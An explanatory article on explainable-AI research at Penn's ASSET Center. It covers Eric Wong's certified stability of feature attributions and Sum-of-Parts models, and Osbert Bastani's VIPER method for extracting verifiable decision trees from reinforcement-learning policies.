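# Explainable AI research at Penn's ASSET Center

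## What the Penn program studies and how explanations are judged

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to show why a machine-learning system produced a given output. Most machine-learning systems today are neural networks, which are functions with millions or billions of numerical settings that a computer adjusts until they fit example data. No programmer wrote the resulting rules, so nobody can find them by reading the code. A doctor who uses a neural network for diagnosis gets a label and a confidence score but no reasons.

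The ASSET Center (AI-enabled Systems: Safe, Explainable and Trustworthy) at the University of Pennsylvania's engineering school works on this problem and the wider one of making AI safe. Two of its faculty, Eric Wong and Osbert Bastani, have taken quite different approaches to explanation.

### The center, its people and its money

Penn Engineering opened the ASSET Center in the summer of 2022 under Rajeev Alur, a computer scientist who works on formal methods, the use of mathematical proof to check that software behaves as intended. By late 2023 it had more than 40 faculty and 50 students. Alur is still the director, according to the center's website, and Pappas (2026) calls him the founding director in *Twelve ASSET Center Ph.D. Students Named 2026 AWS Fellows*.

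Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, funds a group of doctoral students each year. According to the ASSET Center, it supported ten in each of the first two years, then gave $840,000 for twelve in 2025 and the same amount for another twelve in 2026, or $70,000 a student. Only some of these students work on explanation. Helen Jin, a 2025 recipient whom Wong advises, develops explanations that surgeons and cosmologists can use. Among the 2026 fellows, Wong's student Cassandra Goldberg studies how large general-purpose networks represent concepts, while others work on coding agents, databases or statistical uncertainty.

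The largest grant specifically for explanation comes from the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government funder of medical technology. In October 2024, the ASSET Center's *AI Meets Medicine* announced the award of $7 million over four years. Alur leads the project, and the co-investigators include Wong, the computer scientist Mayur Naik and several physicians. Alur promised predictions "accompanied with explanations that clinicians can trust". The announcement lists breast cancer, heart attacks and sepsis as targets. ARPA-H's *Safe and Explainable AI-enabled Decision Making for Personalized Treatment* lists in-hospital cardiac arrest instead of heart attacks. In a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping, whereas a heart attack is a blockage of its blood supply.

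HigherGov, which republishes federal spending data, lists the award as exactly $6,850,181, running from 30 August 2024 to 29 August 2028, so it passed its midpoint in August 2026. That record dates from April 2025, but more recent information comes from a clinical study that almost certainly belongs to the same project. The study's registry entry, which Syfrah (2024) reproduces and Penn last updated in February 2026, repeats the grant's summary nearly word for word, though it doesn't name ARPA-H. One of the contacts in DecenTrialz's *Safe and Explainable AI* also appears in Penn's photograph of the award team. The study began in November 2025, is meant to cover the records of 300,000 patients, and should finish in November 2028. Its plan includes "certified guarantees for explanations", which is Wong's specialty.

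Alur also uses medicine to make his main point about trust, arguing in the ASSET Center's *About ASSET* that trustworthiness "depends on the person who needs to trust it". A patient whose device makes its own decisions about delivering medication might care more about safety, while a clinician might care more about explainability because she needs to understand the reasons behind a diagnosis. If Alur is right, no explanation is good for everyone. Wong's research group agrees on its blog, DebugML, where it lists the intended audience among the things that determine what a good explanation contains.

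Justified trust is reliance that matches how reliable the system is. A clinician with this kind of trust follows the system's advice where it tends to be right and overrides it where it tends to fail. But she can also feel sure of a system that is often wrong, so an explanation that only makes her more confident could make her trust less justified.

### Scoring the parts of a picture

*Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) starts with a 224-by-224-pixel photograph of a goldfish. A Vision Transformer, a neural network that processes an image as a grid of patches, labels the photograph "Goldfish". The question is which parts of the photograph produced that label.

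A feature attribution is an explanation that scores or selects the parts of an input that mattered to a prediction. These parts, or features, might be words in a text or patches in an image. Cutting the goldfish photograph into squares 28 pixels wide, for example, gives 64 features. An attribution method scores each square, and researchers commonly keep the top quarter, 16 squares, as the explanation.

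Two methods dominate this literature. LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, makes many copies of the photograph with random parts blanked out and records the model's output on each. It then fits a simple linear formula to those outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. Each part's score is its coefficient in that formula.

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017. It applies the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. A square's score is the average change in the model's output when that square is added to the visible ones, over every order in which the squares could appear. In practice, SHAP estimates this average.

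Both methods rely on masking, or blanking out some features of an input to see how the prediction changes. Masking can also be used to test an explanation. Suppose the image $x$ is a list of $n$ features, $f$ is the classifier, and $\alpha$ is a list of $n$ zeros and ones in which a one marks a selected feature. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry gives $x \odot \alpha$, the image with the unselected features blanked out, and $f(x \odot \alpha)$ is the classifier's output on what remains. Xue and colleagues call a selection consistent if $f(x \odot \alpha)$ has the same top label as $f(x)$, the output on the full image.

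The quarter of the goldfish photograph that SHAP ranks highest passes that test, because the network still outputs "Goldfish" with the rest hidden. But when the researchers reveal one more 28-pixel square, the label changes to "Axolotl", a salamander. Showing more of the goldfish should strengthen the evidence for the original label, so something is wrong with the explanation, the model or both. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) shows the same problem with a LIME explanation for a loggerhead sea turtle, where adding three features changes the prediction to "Coral Reef". In a chest X-ray from the 2023 paper, a single square makes a large difference to a pneumonia detector's confidence, and the consequences there would be more serious.

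LIME and SHAP produce post-hoc explanations: they explain, after the fact, a model that nobody built to explain itself. The model would make exactly the same prediction if no one ever ran them. The alternative is to build the explanation into the model. A self-attributing model makes its prediction as a weighted sum of terms, each computed from a known subset of the input:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \theta(x)_i \, h(x_{G_i})$$

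Here $G_i$ is a group of features, $h$ scores that group alone, and $\theta(x)_i$ is the weight on the score. For the goldfish, one group might cover the head and another the tail fin. The head's contribution is a term in the sum, so nobody has to estimate it afterwards. Sum-of-Parts, a method from Wong's group, produces models of this kind.

Some post-hoc attribution methods fail sanity checks, and others pass. You, Qu and colleagues (2025) therefore overgeneralize in *Sum-of-Parts* when they justify the extra work of built-in explanations by writing that post-hoc attributions fail these checks. In one of the experiments they cite, Julius Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's learned weights with random ones and checked whether its attribution maps changed, as they should. Some methods produced nearly the same map, but others, including plain gradients, passed. You and colleagues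 acknowledge that a model with built-in explanations is only as interpretable as its groups. The sum gives the size of the head's contribution, but how $h$ turned the head's pixels into that number remains obscure.

### Plausible, faithful, stable

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its prediction, and plausible if it looks right to a person. An explanation can easily be one without being the other. Suppose that nearly every goldfish in the training photographs sat in a glass bowl, and that the network learned to respond to the rim of the bowl. An attribution that marked the fish would be plausible but unfaithful. One that marked the rim would look like a mistake, but it would be faithful and more useful to an engineer, who could see from it that the classifier will fail on a goldfish in a pond. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also treats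 faithfulness as a matter of what the model does with an input, regardless of what a human would do with it.

Faithfulness is harder to measure than to define because the standard tests can give different results. Comprehensiveness removes the top-scoring features and measures how far the model's confidence falls. Sufficiency measures the fall when only those features are kept. Suppose either the fish or the bowl is enough for a model to label an image "Goldfish", and the explanation marks only the fish. Removing the fish changes little because the bowl is still there, so the explanation scores poorly on comprehensiveness. It scores well on sufficiency because the fish alone preserves the label. A paper that reports only one of these scores omits important information about the explanation's faithfulness.

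Masking raises another doubt, because a network trained on whole photographs may never have processed one that was three-quarters blank. Its output may then depend more on the blanks than on the fish. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this by defining an attribution as faithful only if its scores predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone alters the input, and only if the model's training covered alterations of that kind. By that standard, the axolotl result is ambiguous. SHAP may have picked the wrong squares, or the network may be unreliable on masked images. Xue and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that Vision Transformers stay accurate with only a fraction of the image visible. That is a fair defense of masking on average, but it does not show which explanation is right for any single flip.

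The property that Wong's group has studied most closely is stability. A set of selected features is stable when adding further features to it does not change the prediction. In symbols, $\alpha$ is stable if

$$f(x \odot \alpha') \cong f(x \odot \alpha) \quad \text{for every } \alpha' \succeq \alpha,$$

where $\cong$ means that the top label is the same and $\alpha' \succeq \alpha$ means that $\alpha'$ contains every feature in $\alpha$ and possibly more. The goldfish explanation fails because of one square. Proving that an explanation passes is much more work: with 16 of 64 squares selected, 48 remain, and there are $2^{48}$ ways to add some of them, about 281 trillion. For this reason the Penn papers mostly work with weaker versions that limit how many features one may add.

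An explanation that selects all 64 squares is stable because there is nothing left to add, but it is worthless because it doesn't show which parts of the picture mattered. Xue and colleagues note this case and ask for explanations that are concise as well as stable. A classifier that outputs "Goldfish" for every image also makes every selection stable, so a stability figure means little without the model's accuracy.

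A short, stable selection may also not be faithful. If the photograph showed two goldfish, the squares covering either one might keep the label unchanged no matter which other squares were added. Each selection would correctly identify squares that suffice for the label, but would not establish which fish the network relied on when it processed the full image.

Researchers outside Penn also call an explanation "stable" if it comes out the same when the analysis is repeated on fresh samples, but this doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing* (2026) examines a fake-speech detector and a map of the weights it places on thirteen layers of a speech network. The map was almost perfectly reproducible, and its most heavily weighted cell never changed over 200 resamplings of the data. A separate test of faithfulness gave a correlation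 of 0.62 for replayed recordings, which is decent evidence that the map is faithful for them. For computer-generated speech the correlation was −0.28, which is not evidence either way with so few layers, so the test did not establish that the map explains how the detector handles that kind of fake.

### Three positions

Researchers have responded to these difficulties in different ways. Wong's group holds that explanations need guarantees. These can come from a certificate that bounds how an explanation behaves when someone adds features to it, or from a model like Sum-of-Parts, in which the explanation is part of the computation. A more drastic view is that researchers should replace the network with a program small enough to check. Bastani's VIPER does this for systems that choose actions, by training a decision tree to imitate a neural network and then proving properties of the tree. A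 third position is that a certificate or proof is not enough to justify trust until user studies show that people decide better with the explanation than without it. The ARPA-H project has not yet promised such a result. Its registry entry describes a study of past patient records whose three primary outcomes are all algorithms to develop and evaluate.

These projects are related but do not form a common program. The many faculty at the ASSET Center share seminars and funding, but not a theory of explanation. René Vidal's students build image classifiers that are explainable by design, and Naik combines neural networks with logical rules. Penn Medicine's list of pilot projects includes one, led by other researchers, on interpretable AI for monitoring resuscitation in the delivery room. Bastani developed VIPER at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama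 and published it in 2018, before he joined Penn and four years before ASSET existed. When the center profiled him in 2023, he talked about chatbots that report how certain they are and about training glaucoma models on data from patients of African ancestry.

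## Eric Wong's approach: explanations that carry a guarantee

Wong's group offers two kinds of guarantee: a certificate for an existing explanation, and a model with the explanation built in.

### Certifying an explanation by smoothing

Nobody can check all 281 trillion additions to the goldfish explanation. Xue and colleagues got around this in 2023 by altering the classifier so that no single square could have much influence on it. Their method, Multiplicative Smoothing, makes many copies of the image, keeps each feature with probability $\lambda$ and blanks it otherwise, then averages the classifier's outputs over the copies. If $h$ is the original classifier and $s$ is a random list of zeros and ones, the smoothed classifier is

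$$f(x) = \mathbb{E}_s\,[\,h(x \odot s)\,], \qquad \Pr[s_i = 1] = \lambda .$$

A square that someone adds to the explanation can affect only the copies that keep it, which are a share $\lambda$ of the total. Class scores run from 0 to 1, so in each of those copies a score can move by at most 1. One added square therefore moves the average score of any class by at most $\lambda$. At worst the top score falls by $\lambda$ while the runner-up rises by $\lambda$, which narrows the gap between them by $2\lambda$. The label is safe as long as the number of added squares is no more than

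$$r = \frac{g_A - g_B}{2\lambda},$$

where $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the smoothed classifier's top two scores when only the explanation is visible.

Suppose the gap is 0.8 and $\lambda = 1/4$. Then $r = 0.8/0.5 = 1.6$, and the certificate covers one added square. The gap can never exceed 1, so at this $\lambda$ no certificate can cover more than two. Lowering $\lambda$ to 1/8 raises the maximum to four, but it also leaves the classifier with fewer squares to work from. The goldfish explanation has 16 of the photograph's 64 squares, and at $\lambda = 1/4$ each copy keeps only about four of those 16.

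The certificate is a proof and involves no sampling error. If each of the 64 squares were kept or blanked independently, there would be $2^{64}$ possible copies to average over. But the argument above requires only that each square, taken alone, have the right probability of being kept, so Xue and colleagues link the choices to produce just 64 distinct copies and average over all of them. They also explain that the usual kind of smoothing, which adds random noise, would not work here because noise can give a blanked feature a non-zero value, which leaks information that the explanation left out.

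The proved radii are probably too cautious. When the researchers used an automated attack to try to change the labels of 250 images, the explanations often held up at radii of up to half the image. The more serious problem is that the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, which is less accurate than the original. Xue and colleagues called the loss of accuracy small, although it was pronounced for ResNet50, an older type of image network. Two years later, Jin and colleagues, who include Xue and Wong, listed "severe performance trade-offs" among the method's limitations.

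### Estimating the stability rate

The replacement, the Stability Certification Algorithm, works on any classifier without smoothing. It asks how often an addition leaves the label unchanged. Let $\Delta_r(\alpha)$ be the set of all selections that contain $\alpha$ and at most $r$ further features. The stability rate is

$$\tau_r = \Pr_{\alpha' \sim \Delta_r(\alpha)}\left[\, f(x \odot \alpha') \cong f(x \odot \alpha) \,\right],$$

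with every selection in the set equally likely.

The algorithm estimates this rate much as a pollster estimates a vote. It draws $N$ selections at random, runs the classifier on each, and reports the share that keep the label. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average can stray from the true one, shows that the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if

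$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, this is $\ln(40)/0.02$, or 185 samples. The formula doesn't depend on the number of features, so 185 samples are enough for an image of any size. Halving the error requires four times as many samples.

Explanations that look alike can have different stability rates. In an example on DebugML, LIME and SHAP select similar parts of the same image, but at radius 2 the stability rate is 0.37 for LIME's selection and 0.76 for SHAP's.

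Jin and colleagues compared the two certificates on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 10,653 tweets from the TweetEval dataset, using 150 samples for each explanation. The smoothing certificates did not extend past radius 2 for $\lambda = 1/4$, as the formula requires, while the sampled ones remained informative at much larger radii. On RoBERTa, the language model in the study, smoothing was competitive at small radii, but only at $\lambda = 1/8$. LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates on the image models, and every method beat randomly selected features. The methods were harder to distinguish on the tweets.

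This comparison favors the new algorithm because the two methods' percentages measure different things. To put both on one chart, the researchers calculated the share of inputs for which smoothing certifies a radius of at least $r$. A smoothing result of 70% therefore means that 70% of the inputs have a proof covering every addition up to that size. The same figure is a much weaker result for the sampling method, where it means that about 70% of random additions do no harm.

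The goldfish example shows how much weaker this guarantee is. Suppose that, of the 48 unselected squares, only the one that turns the goldfish into an axolotl changes the label. At radius 1 there are 49 equally likely selections, including the one that adds nothing, and 48 of them keep the label. The explanation that Xue and colleagues chose to illustrate brittleness would then have a stability rate of 98%.

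Taking more samples reduces the error but doesn't prove that the label is stable. Jin and colleagues also give a theorem for the case where every sample keeps the label. They describe it as certifying "hard stability", by which they mean that no addition up to size $r$ can change the label. But the theorem establishes only that, with high confidence, a random addition changes the label with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Their photographs have 196 patches, of which the explanation selects 49, so there are 10,879 ways to add up to two more. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, more than a thousand of those could still change the label.

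Random additions may also differ from the ones that matter in practice. A clinician who wants to look beyond the highlighted part of an X-ray will look at the next most suspicious area, not a random one. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates are statistical and do not protect against an adversary, which "may be insufficient in some high-stakes settings". Drawing uniformly also favors large sets of features, because they outnumber small ones. At radius 2, about 99% of the possible selections add exactly two patches, so the rate barely reflects what happens when only one is added. The paper mentions a stricter alternative that measures each size separately and takes the lowest rate, which seems better for medical use.

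Smoothing still has some use in the newer work. Mild smoothing, with $\lambda$ at 1/2 or above, generally raised the stability rate with little loss of accuracy. To explain this, Jin and colleagues split the classifier's output into terms that each contribute only when a particular set of features is visible. Smoothing multiplies a three-feature term by $\lambda^3$, or 1/8 at $\lambda = 1/2$, so it weakens the combinations through which an added feature can change the label. In their theorem, smoothing multiplies the gap between the guaranteed stability rate and 1 by $\lambda$, so a guarantee of 80% becomes 90% at $\lambda = 1/2$. However, the theorem uses the same margin between competing labels before and after smoothing, and smoothing can also narrow that margin.

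None of these certificates covers the attribution method itself. LIME and SHAP rely on random sampling, so a second run may rank the features differently. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) address this problem in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, using hypothesis tests to establish with high probability that the top-ranked features belong at the top.

### Why single-feature scores fail

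A stable explanation can still misdescribe the model, and the case for building the explanation in starts from a reason to expect this. When features matter only in combination, no set of single-feature scores can describe what each contributes. Take a model with three features, each either present (1) or blank (0), whose output is

$$p(x) = x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 .$$

With all three present, the output is 2. To test a set of scores, You and colleagues start from a blank input, insert some of the features, and compare the change in output with the sum of their scores. The difference is the insertion error. The table shows this error for every non-empty subset.

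| Features inserted | Change in output | Scores (0, 1, 0) | Shapley values (½, 1, ½) | Groups {1,2} and {2,3}, scored 1 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| {2} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {3} | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| {1,2} | 1 | 1 | 1½ | 1 |
| {1,3} | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| {2,3} | 1 | 1 | 1½ | 1 |
| {1,2,3} | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total error** | | **2** | **4** | **0** |

No single-feature scores $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$ can bring the total error below 2. The errors on {2}, {1,3} and {1,2,3} are $|\alpha_2|$, $|\alpha_1 + \alpha_3|$ and $|2 - \alpha_1 - \alpha_2 - \alpha_3|$. The three quantities inside the bars add up to 2, so their absolute values add up to at least 2. The scores (0, 1, 0) reach this minimum, but they score features 1 and 3 at zero even though removing either one halves the output. The Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, have the same total error as scoring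 every feature zero.

A group contributes its score only when all its features are present, so the last column has no errors. Weiqiu You and colleagues prove that a polynomial with $m$ terms never needs more than $m$ groups. The result is modest, because any function of which features are present can be written as a sum of group terms using up to $2^n$ groups, where $n$ is the number of features. Whether a model can find a few good groups in a photograph has to be tested by experiment.

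You and colleagues conjecture that the minimum total error for functions of this kind grows exponentially with the number of features, though DebugML had earlier presented this as a theorem. They calculated the minimum for up to 20 features and fitted an exponential curve to the results. The total is summed over every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each new feature. With 18 features in the same pattern, scoring them all zero gives a total error of 128 across 262,144 subsets, so the failure is confined to the few subsets in which the combinations are complete.

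*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves another negative result, this one about methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline inputs. It is linear if, when the model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP satisfies both conditions. The paper proves that, for model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, such scores cannot guarantee better than random guessing about how the model responds when a feature changes slightly.

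The difficulty arises even with one feature. Suppose a lender's model uses only a credit score, the applicant has 700, and the baseline is 600. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at 700 minus the output at 600. If the attribution is positive, the output could still be either rising or falling at 700, so the applicant can't tell from it whether a higher score would help her. This is a worst-case result, but Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures on eight standard datasets.

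In reply, You and colleagues write that this theorem concerns complicated functions, whereas theirs shows attribution failing on very simple ones. The distinction is fair, and three features are enough to show the failure. But You and colleagues are wrong to write that Bilodeau and colleagues offer no clear suggestion of where to go next. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about the model and then running it many times to find out, which is what the Stability Certification Algorithm, from Wong's own group, does.

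### Sum-of-Parts

Sum-of-Parts, which You and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, turns an existing network into a self-attributing model. For a photograph, a group generator first proposes up to 20 groups of patches. The generator is an attention module that learns which patches belong together, and each group contains its top-scoring 20% of patches, about 39 out of 196. The backbone, a pre-trained Vision Transformer, then classifies the photograph once for each group, with everything outside that group blanked out. A group selector compares the backbone's internal representation of each group with the class in question and assigns the group a weight, which is often zero. The final score is the weighted sum that defines a self-attributing model, with the backbone as $h$ and the selector's weights as $\theta(x)_i$. Training adjusts the generator and the selector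 but not the backbone. It uses only the correct labels, so no one has to outline the object in each photograph.

Sum-of-Parts is less accurate than its backbone. On ImageNet-S, a set of photographs with outlined objects, it had an error rate of 26.7%, against 9.7% for the backbone working on whole images. The next best method, which passed SHAP's top 20% of patches through the same backbone, had an error rate of 30.6%, and its margin of error overlaps with that of Sum-of-Parts. Accuracy also depended on the number of groups. It levelled off at five, and cutting five to two added six percentage points of error, which would erase the lead over SHAP. On a reading-comprehension task the loss was smaller, with an error rate of 36.6% against 31.8% for the backbone, and another converted method tied with Sum-of-Parts.

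The model gives up some accuracy in return for an exact account of its prediction, provided the generator doesn't encode the label in the shapes of the groups. It could in principle do so, because it works from the whole photograph and might recognize the goldfish itself. The weights would then explain very little. To test for this, You and colleagues trained separate "probe" models to guess the label from the shapes alone, where chance is 0.10%. A convolutional network, a standard type of image model, scored exactly 0.10%, and they concluded that the groups do not leak the label. But a simpler linear probe scored 2.62%, about 26 times chance, so the shapes carry some information that the more powerful probe failed to detect. The leak is small, and some of it may come from the object's outline, since a group that fits a fish closely will be fish-shaped.

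The group also tested Sum-of-Parts in cosmology. Maps of weak lensing, the slight distortion of distant galaxies' images by gravity, show where the matter in the universe lies. Cosmologists train networks on simulated maps to estimate two quantities: $\Omega_m$, the share of the universe's energy density that is matter, and $\sigma_8$, which describes how unevenly that matter is spread. The researchers applied Sum-of-Parts to one such network and sorted the resulting groups into voids, which are large regions with little matter, and clusters, where matter is dense. For $\Omega_m$, voids carried 50.7% of the weight on average and clusters carried 34.0%. For $\sigma_8$, the averages were 41.5% for voids and 28.5% for clusters.

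The greater weight on voids agrees with earlier research, which makes it believable. The finding about clusters is less certain. In DebugML's account of the 2023 version, clusters had higher weights for $\sigma_8$, the reverse of the published result. The labels are also loose, because under the study's measure of how well groups match these structures, a group can count as a cluster when as little as 1.5% of its pixels are very dense. The weights describe Sum-of-Parts, and the original network may use the maps differently. Sum-of-Parts had a mean squared error of 0.025 on the maps, compared with 0.009 for the original.

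Even an exact sum leaves much unexplained. It applies to one image, and if someone alters a patch, the generator may produce different groups and the selector may weight them differently. The sum also doesn't show how the backbone arrives at its output for each group. In a goldfish photograph on DebugML, two groups covering most of the fish together contribute 0.3404 to "goldfish", while another group contributes 0.3398 to "hen". An engineer could see how close the result was and which patches contributed to "hen", but not why the backbone outputs "hen" for them.

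## Osbert Bastani's approach: extract a small program and verify it

Sum-of-Parts still contains a neural network. Osbert Bastani's approach is to train a network, copy its behavior into a decision tree, and then use only the tree to make decisions. A decision tree is a flowchart of simple tests. Each internal node compares one number with a threshold, and each leaf gives the answer for every case that reaches it.

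A person can read a small tree from top to bottom, and a computer can prove things about even a tree too large to read, because the tests divide all possible inputs into boxes and the answer is the same everywhere in a box. The founding paper, *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018), introduced VIPER mainly to make such proofs possible. Bastani and colleagues contrast it with earlier tree-copying research that focused "on interpretability rather than verification". That research included model extraction, a method Bastani published in 2017 with Carolyn Kim and Hamsa Bastani, which trains a tree to imitate a classifier so that people can inspect the tree. Bastani has also studied, in experiments with users, whether people understand such explanations.

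### Copying a network into a tree

VIPER is for systems that act repeatedly. The standard small example is cart-pole, in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced. The state is four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The actions are the two pushes, and the reward is one point for each step the pole stays up. A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action. Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error, favoring actions that earn more reward.

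Reinforcement learning works much better with networks than with trees. When Bastani and colleagues used an older method to train a tree directly on cart-pole, the tree scored only 104 out of 200 after 200,000 practice runs. VIPER therefore trains a network first and uses it as a teacher for the tree. Training a simple policy to imitate a network's policy is called policy extraction.

Copying a network by fitting a tree to recordings of its behavior can fail because a small mistake can take the tree into a state that the network never reached, where it has no examples to draw on and makes a worse mistake. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) reports severe failures of this kind with short lists of rules instead of trees. On a simulated Moon landing, the lists fitted to recordings crashed the lander at every size, even though the longer lists matched the network's actions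 more often.

DAgger, which Stéphane Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, avoids this by running the student and recording the action the teacher would take in each state the student reaches. With DAgger, the best of Garrido-Merchán's lists scored 155 on the landing task, compared with 221 for the network.

VIPER adds information about how much each mistake costs. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the network's policy from then on. $V(s)$ is the total from following the network straight away. The cost of a single departure from the network is therefore $V(s) - Q(s,a)$. Bastani and colleagues prove that the reward a tree $\pi$ loses relative to the network, over $T$ steps, is exactly the sum of these costs:

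$$\text{reward lost} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_t^{\pi}}\left[\,V_t(s) - Q_t(s,\pi(s))\,\right]$$

Here $d_t^{\pi}$ is the distribution of states that the tree itself reaches at step $t$. The formula explains both main features of the algorithm, which trains on the tree's own states and pays most attention to the expensive ones:

1. Run the current tree and record the states it reaches. In the first round, run the network instead.
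2. Label each state with the action the network would take there.
3. Add these examples to the ones from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a new training set from the collection, picking each state with probability proportional to $V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$.
5. Fit a new tree to that set with CART, a standard tree-fitting algorithm.
6. Repeat, then keep the tree that does best in validation.

Suppose the best action in one state is worth 10 and the worst is worth 0, while in another state the best is worth 10 and the worst 9.8. If the network picks the best action in both, the weights are 10 and 0.2, so the first state is 50 times as likely to enter the training set. A tree with few nodes will therefore use them on states where a mistake would lose a lot of reward. The weight uses the worst action because the algorithm has to set it before the new tree's actions are known.

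Bastani and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong without weights. A long corridor has a prize worth $T$ near its left end, which the player reaches by walking left and turning down at the correct moment, and a prize worth slightly less at its right end. The network goes for the left prize. A policy that always walks left agrees with the network at every step but one, but it misses the turn and earns nothing. A policy that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere and earns nearly as much as the network. An algorithm that counts disagreements will choose the policy that always walks left.

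The same idea improves the guarantee on performance. For DAgger, the reward lost is at most about $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the student's training error and $u$ is the most that one wrong action could cost in any state. In cart-pole, one bad push can forfeit the rest of the game, so $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound grows with $T^2$. For Q-DAgger, the general method behind VIPER, the bound is

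$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T\varepsilon_N + \tilde{O}(1),$$

where $J$ is the negative of the total reward, $\pi^*$ is the network, $\hat\pi$ is the student, and $\varepsilon_N$ weights each error by what a mistake in that state could cost. Take a 200-step game in which the student errs in 1% of states, all of them states where a mistake costs at most 0.2. Leaving aside the last term, DAgger's bound allows a loss of 200 × 200 × 0.01 = 400, which is more than the whole game is worth. Q-DAgger's allows 200 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.4. If the errors fell on the critical states instead, the new bound would be no better than the old one.

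The theorem doesn't cover decision trees because it requires a convex loss function, which they don't have, so VIPER's use of Q-DAgger with trees is a heuristic. Worst-case bounds of the older kind can also be far too loose to use. For a small key-and-door puzzle, Garrido-Merchán calculated that such a bound allowed a difference of about 990 between the network and the rule list, when the actual difference was 0.07. A bound based on the actual effect of each disagreement also gave 0.07, but computing it required a complete model of the puzzle's 16,944 states.

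### Proofs about Pong and cart-pole

Bastani and colleagues used VIPER to extract a decision tree with 769 nodes that plays Atari Pong perfectly, winning 21–0. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same result. A score of 20 required fewer nodes, 127 with VIPER and 3,459 with DAgger.

They then measured the tree's robustness, meaning how far the state can move in any direction before the action changes. This resembles Wong's question of whether adding features changes a label, but for a tree the answer is exact and needs no sampling. For each leaf with a different action, a small optimization problem gives the distance to the nearest state that reaches it, and the shortest of these distances is the robustness. The calculation took under 3 seconds for each of five randomly chosen states. Reluplex, a verifier for neural networks, took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the states and ran out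 of time after an hour on the fifth.

This comparison is less direct than it looks, because the tree's teacher worked from screen images and the researchers trained a different network for Reluplex to check. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, also object that the tools for verifying trees and networks are so different that comparing their running times reveals little about the models. They treat the comparison as a claim about interpretability, which the VIPER paper does not make, but their point about the software is fair. Trees are probably still easier to verify in general. Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025), in *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, still describe networks as hard to analyze despite "tremendous progress" in verifying them.

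A robust policy can still choose the wrong actions. Proving that a controller never loses requires an exact description of the game, which the researchers did not have for Atari Pong, so they wrote a simpler version in which a ball bounces off three walls and a paddle guards the bottom of the screen. The state is five numbers: the ball's position and velocity in two dimensions, and the paddle's position. A network played this game perfectly for the maximum of 250 steps, and VIPER extracted a tree with 31 nodes that also played perfectly.

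Testing can't cover every game, because there are infinitely many starting positions. The proof shows that whenever the ball starts in the top half of the screen, it returns there within 40 steps. The same argument then applies from the new position, so the ball never gets past the paddle. Both the ball's motion and the tree follow linear rules within each region of the state space, so the claim can be written as a large formula made of linear inequalities. The researchers gave the formula's negation to Z3, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. If no such values exist, the controller can't lose.

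Z3 found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. The researchers examined this counterexample by hand and found two ways to repair the system. One was to add a node at the top of the tree that forces a safer action in the region where the tree was choosing badly. The other was to lengthen the paddle from 8 units to 9 without changing the tree. With either repair, Z3 then proved that the controller never loses. Every check took less than 5 seconds.

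The cart-pole results come with more conditions. A three-node tree (one test and two actions) earned a perfect score, and Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up for the first ten steps, using a linear approximation of the physics. The researchers also wanted to prove that the system settles to rest with the pole upright, which control engineers call stability (unrelated to Wong's use of the word). Neither the tree nor the network it came from had this property, because the reward only required the pole not to fall. So they extracted a new tree from a conventional controller and proved that it was stable in a small region around the upright position, again using an approximation of the physics.

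### What the proofs leave out

The counterexample in toy Pong did not arise for the original network. This is a problem for using the tree to explain the network, because a person studying the tree would have found a fault that the network didn't share. The final proof also applies only to the tree, and the network may have faults of its own that nobody has found. VIPER avoids this difficulty only if the tree replaces the network, because the tree then no longer has to be a faithful explanation of another system.

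Someone also has to choose the tree's input variables. The Pong tree uses numbers such as the ball's position and the paddle's velocity, which the researchers extracted from the screen images. A proof about the tree would not cover errors in that extraction. Bastani and colleagues consider relying on such variables reasonable for safety-critical systems, since most verification already needs a model written in terms of them.

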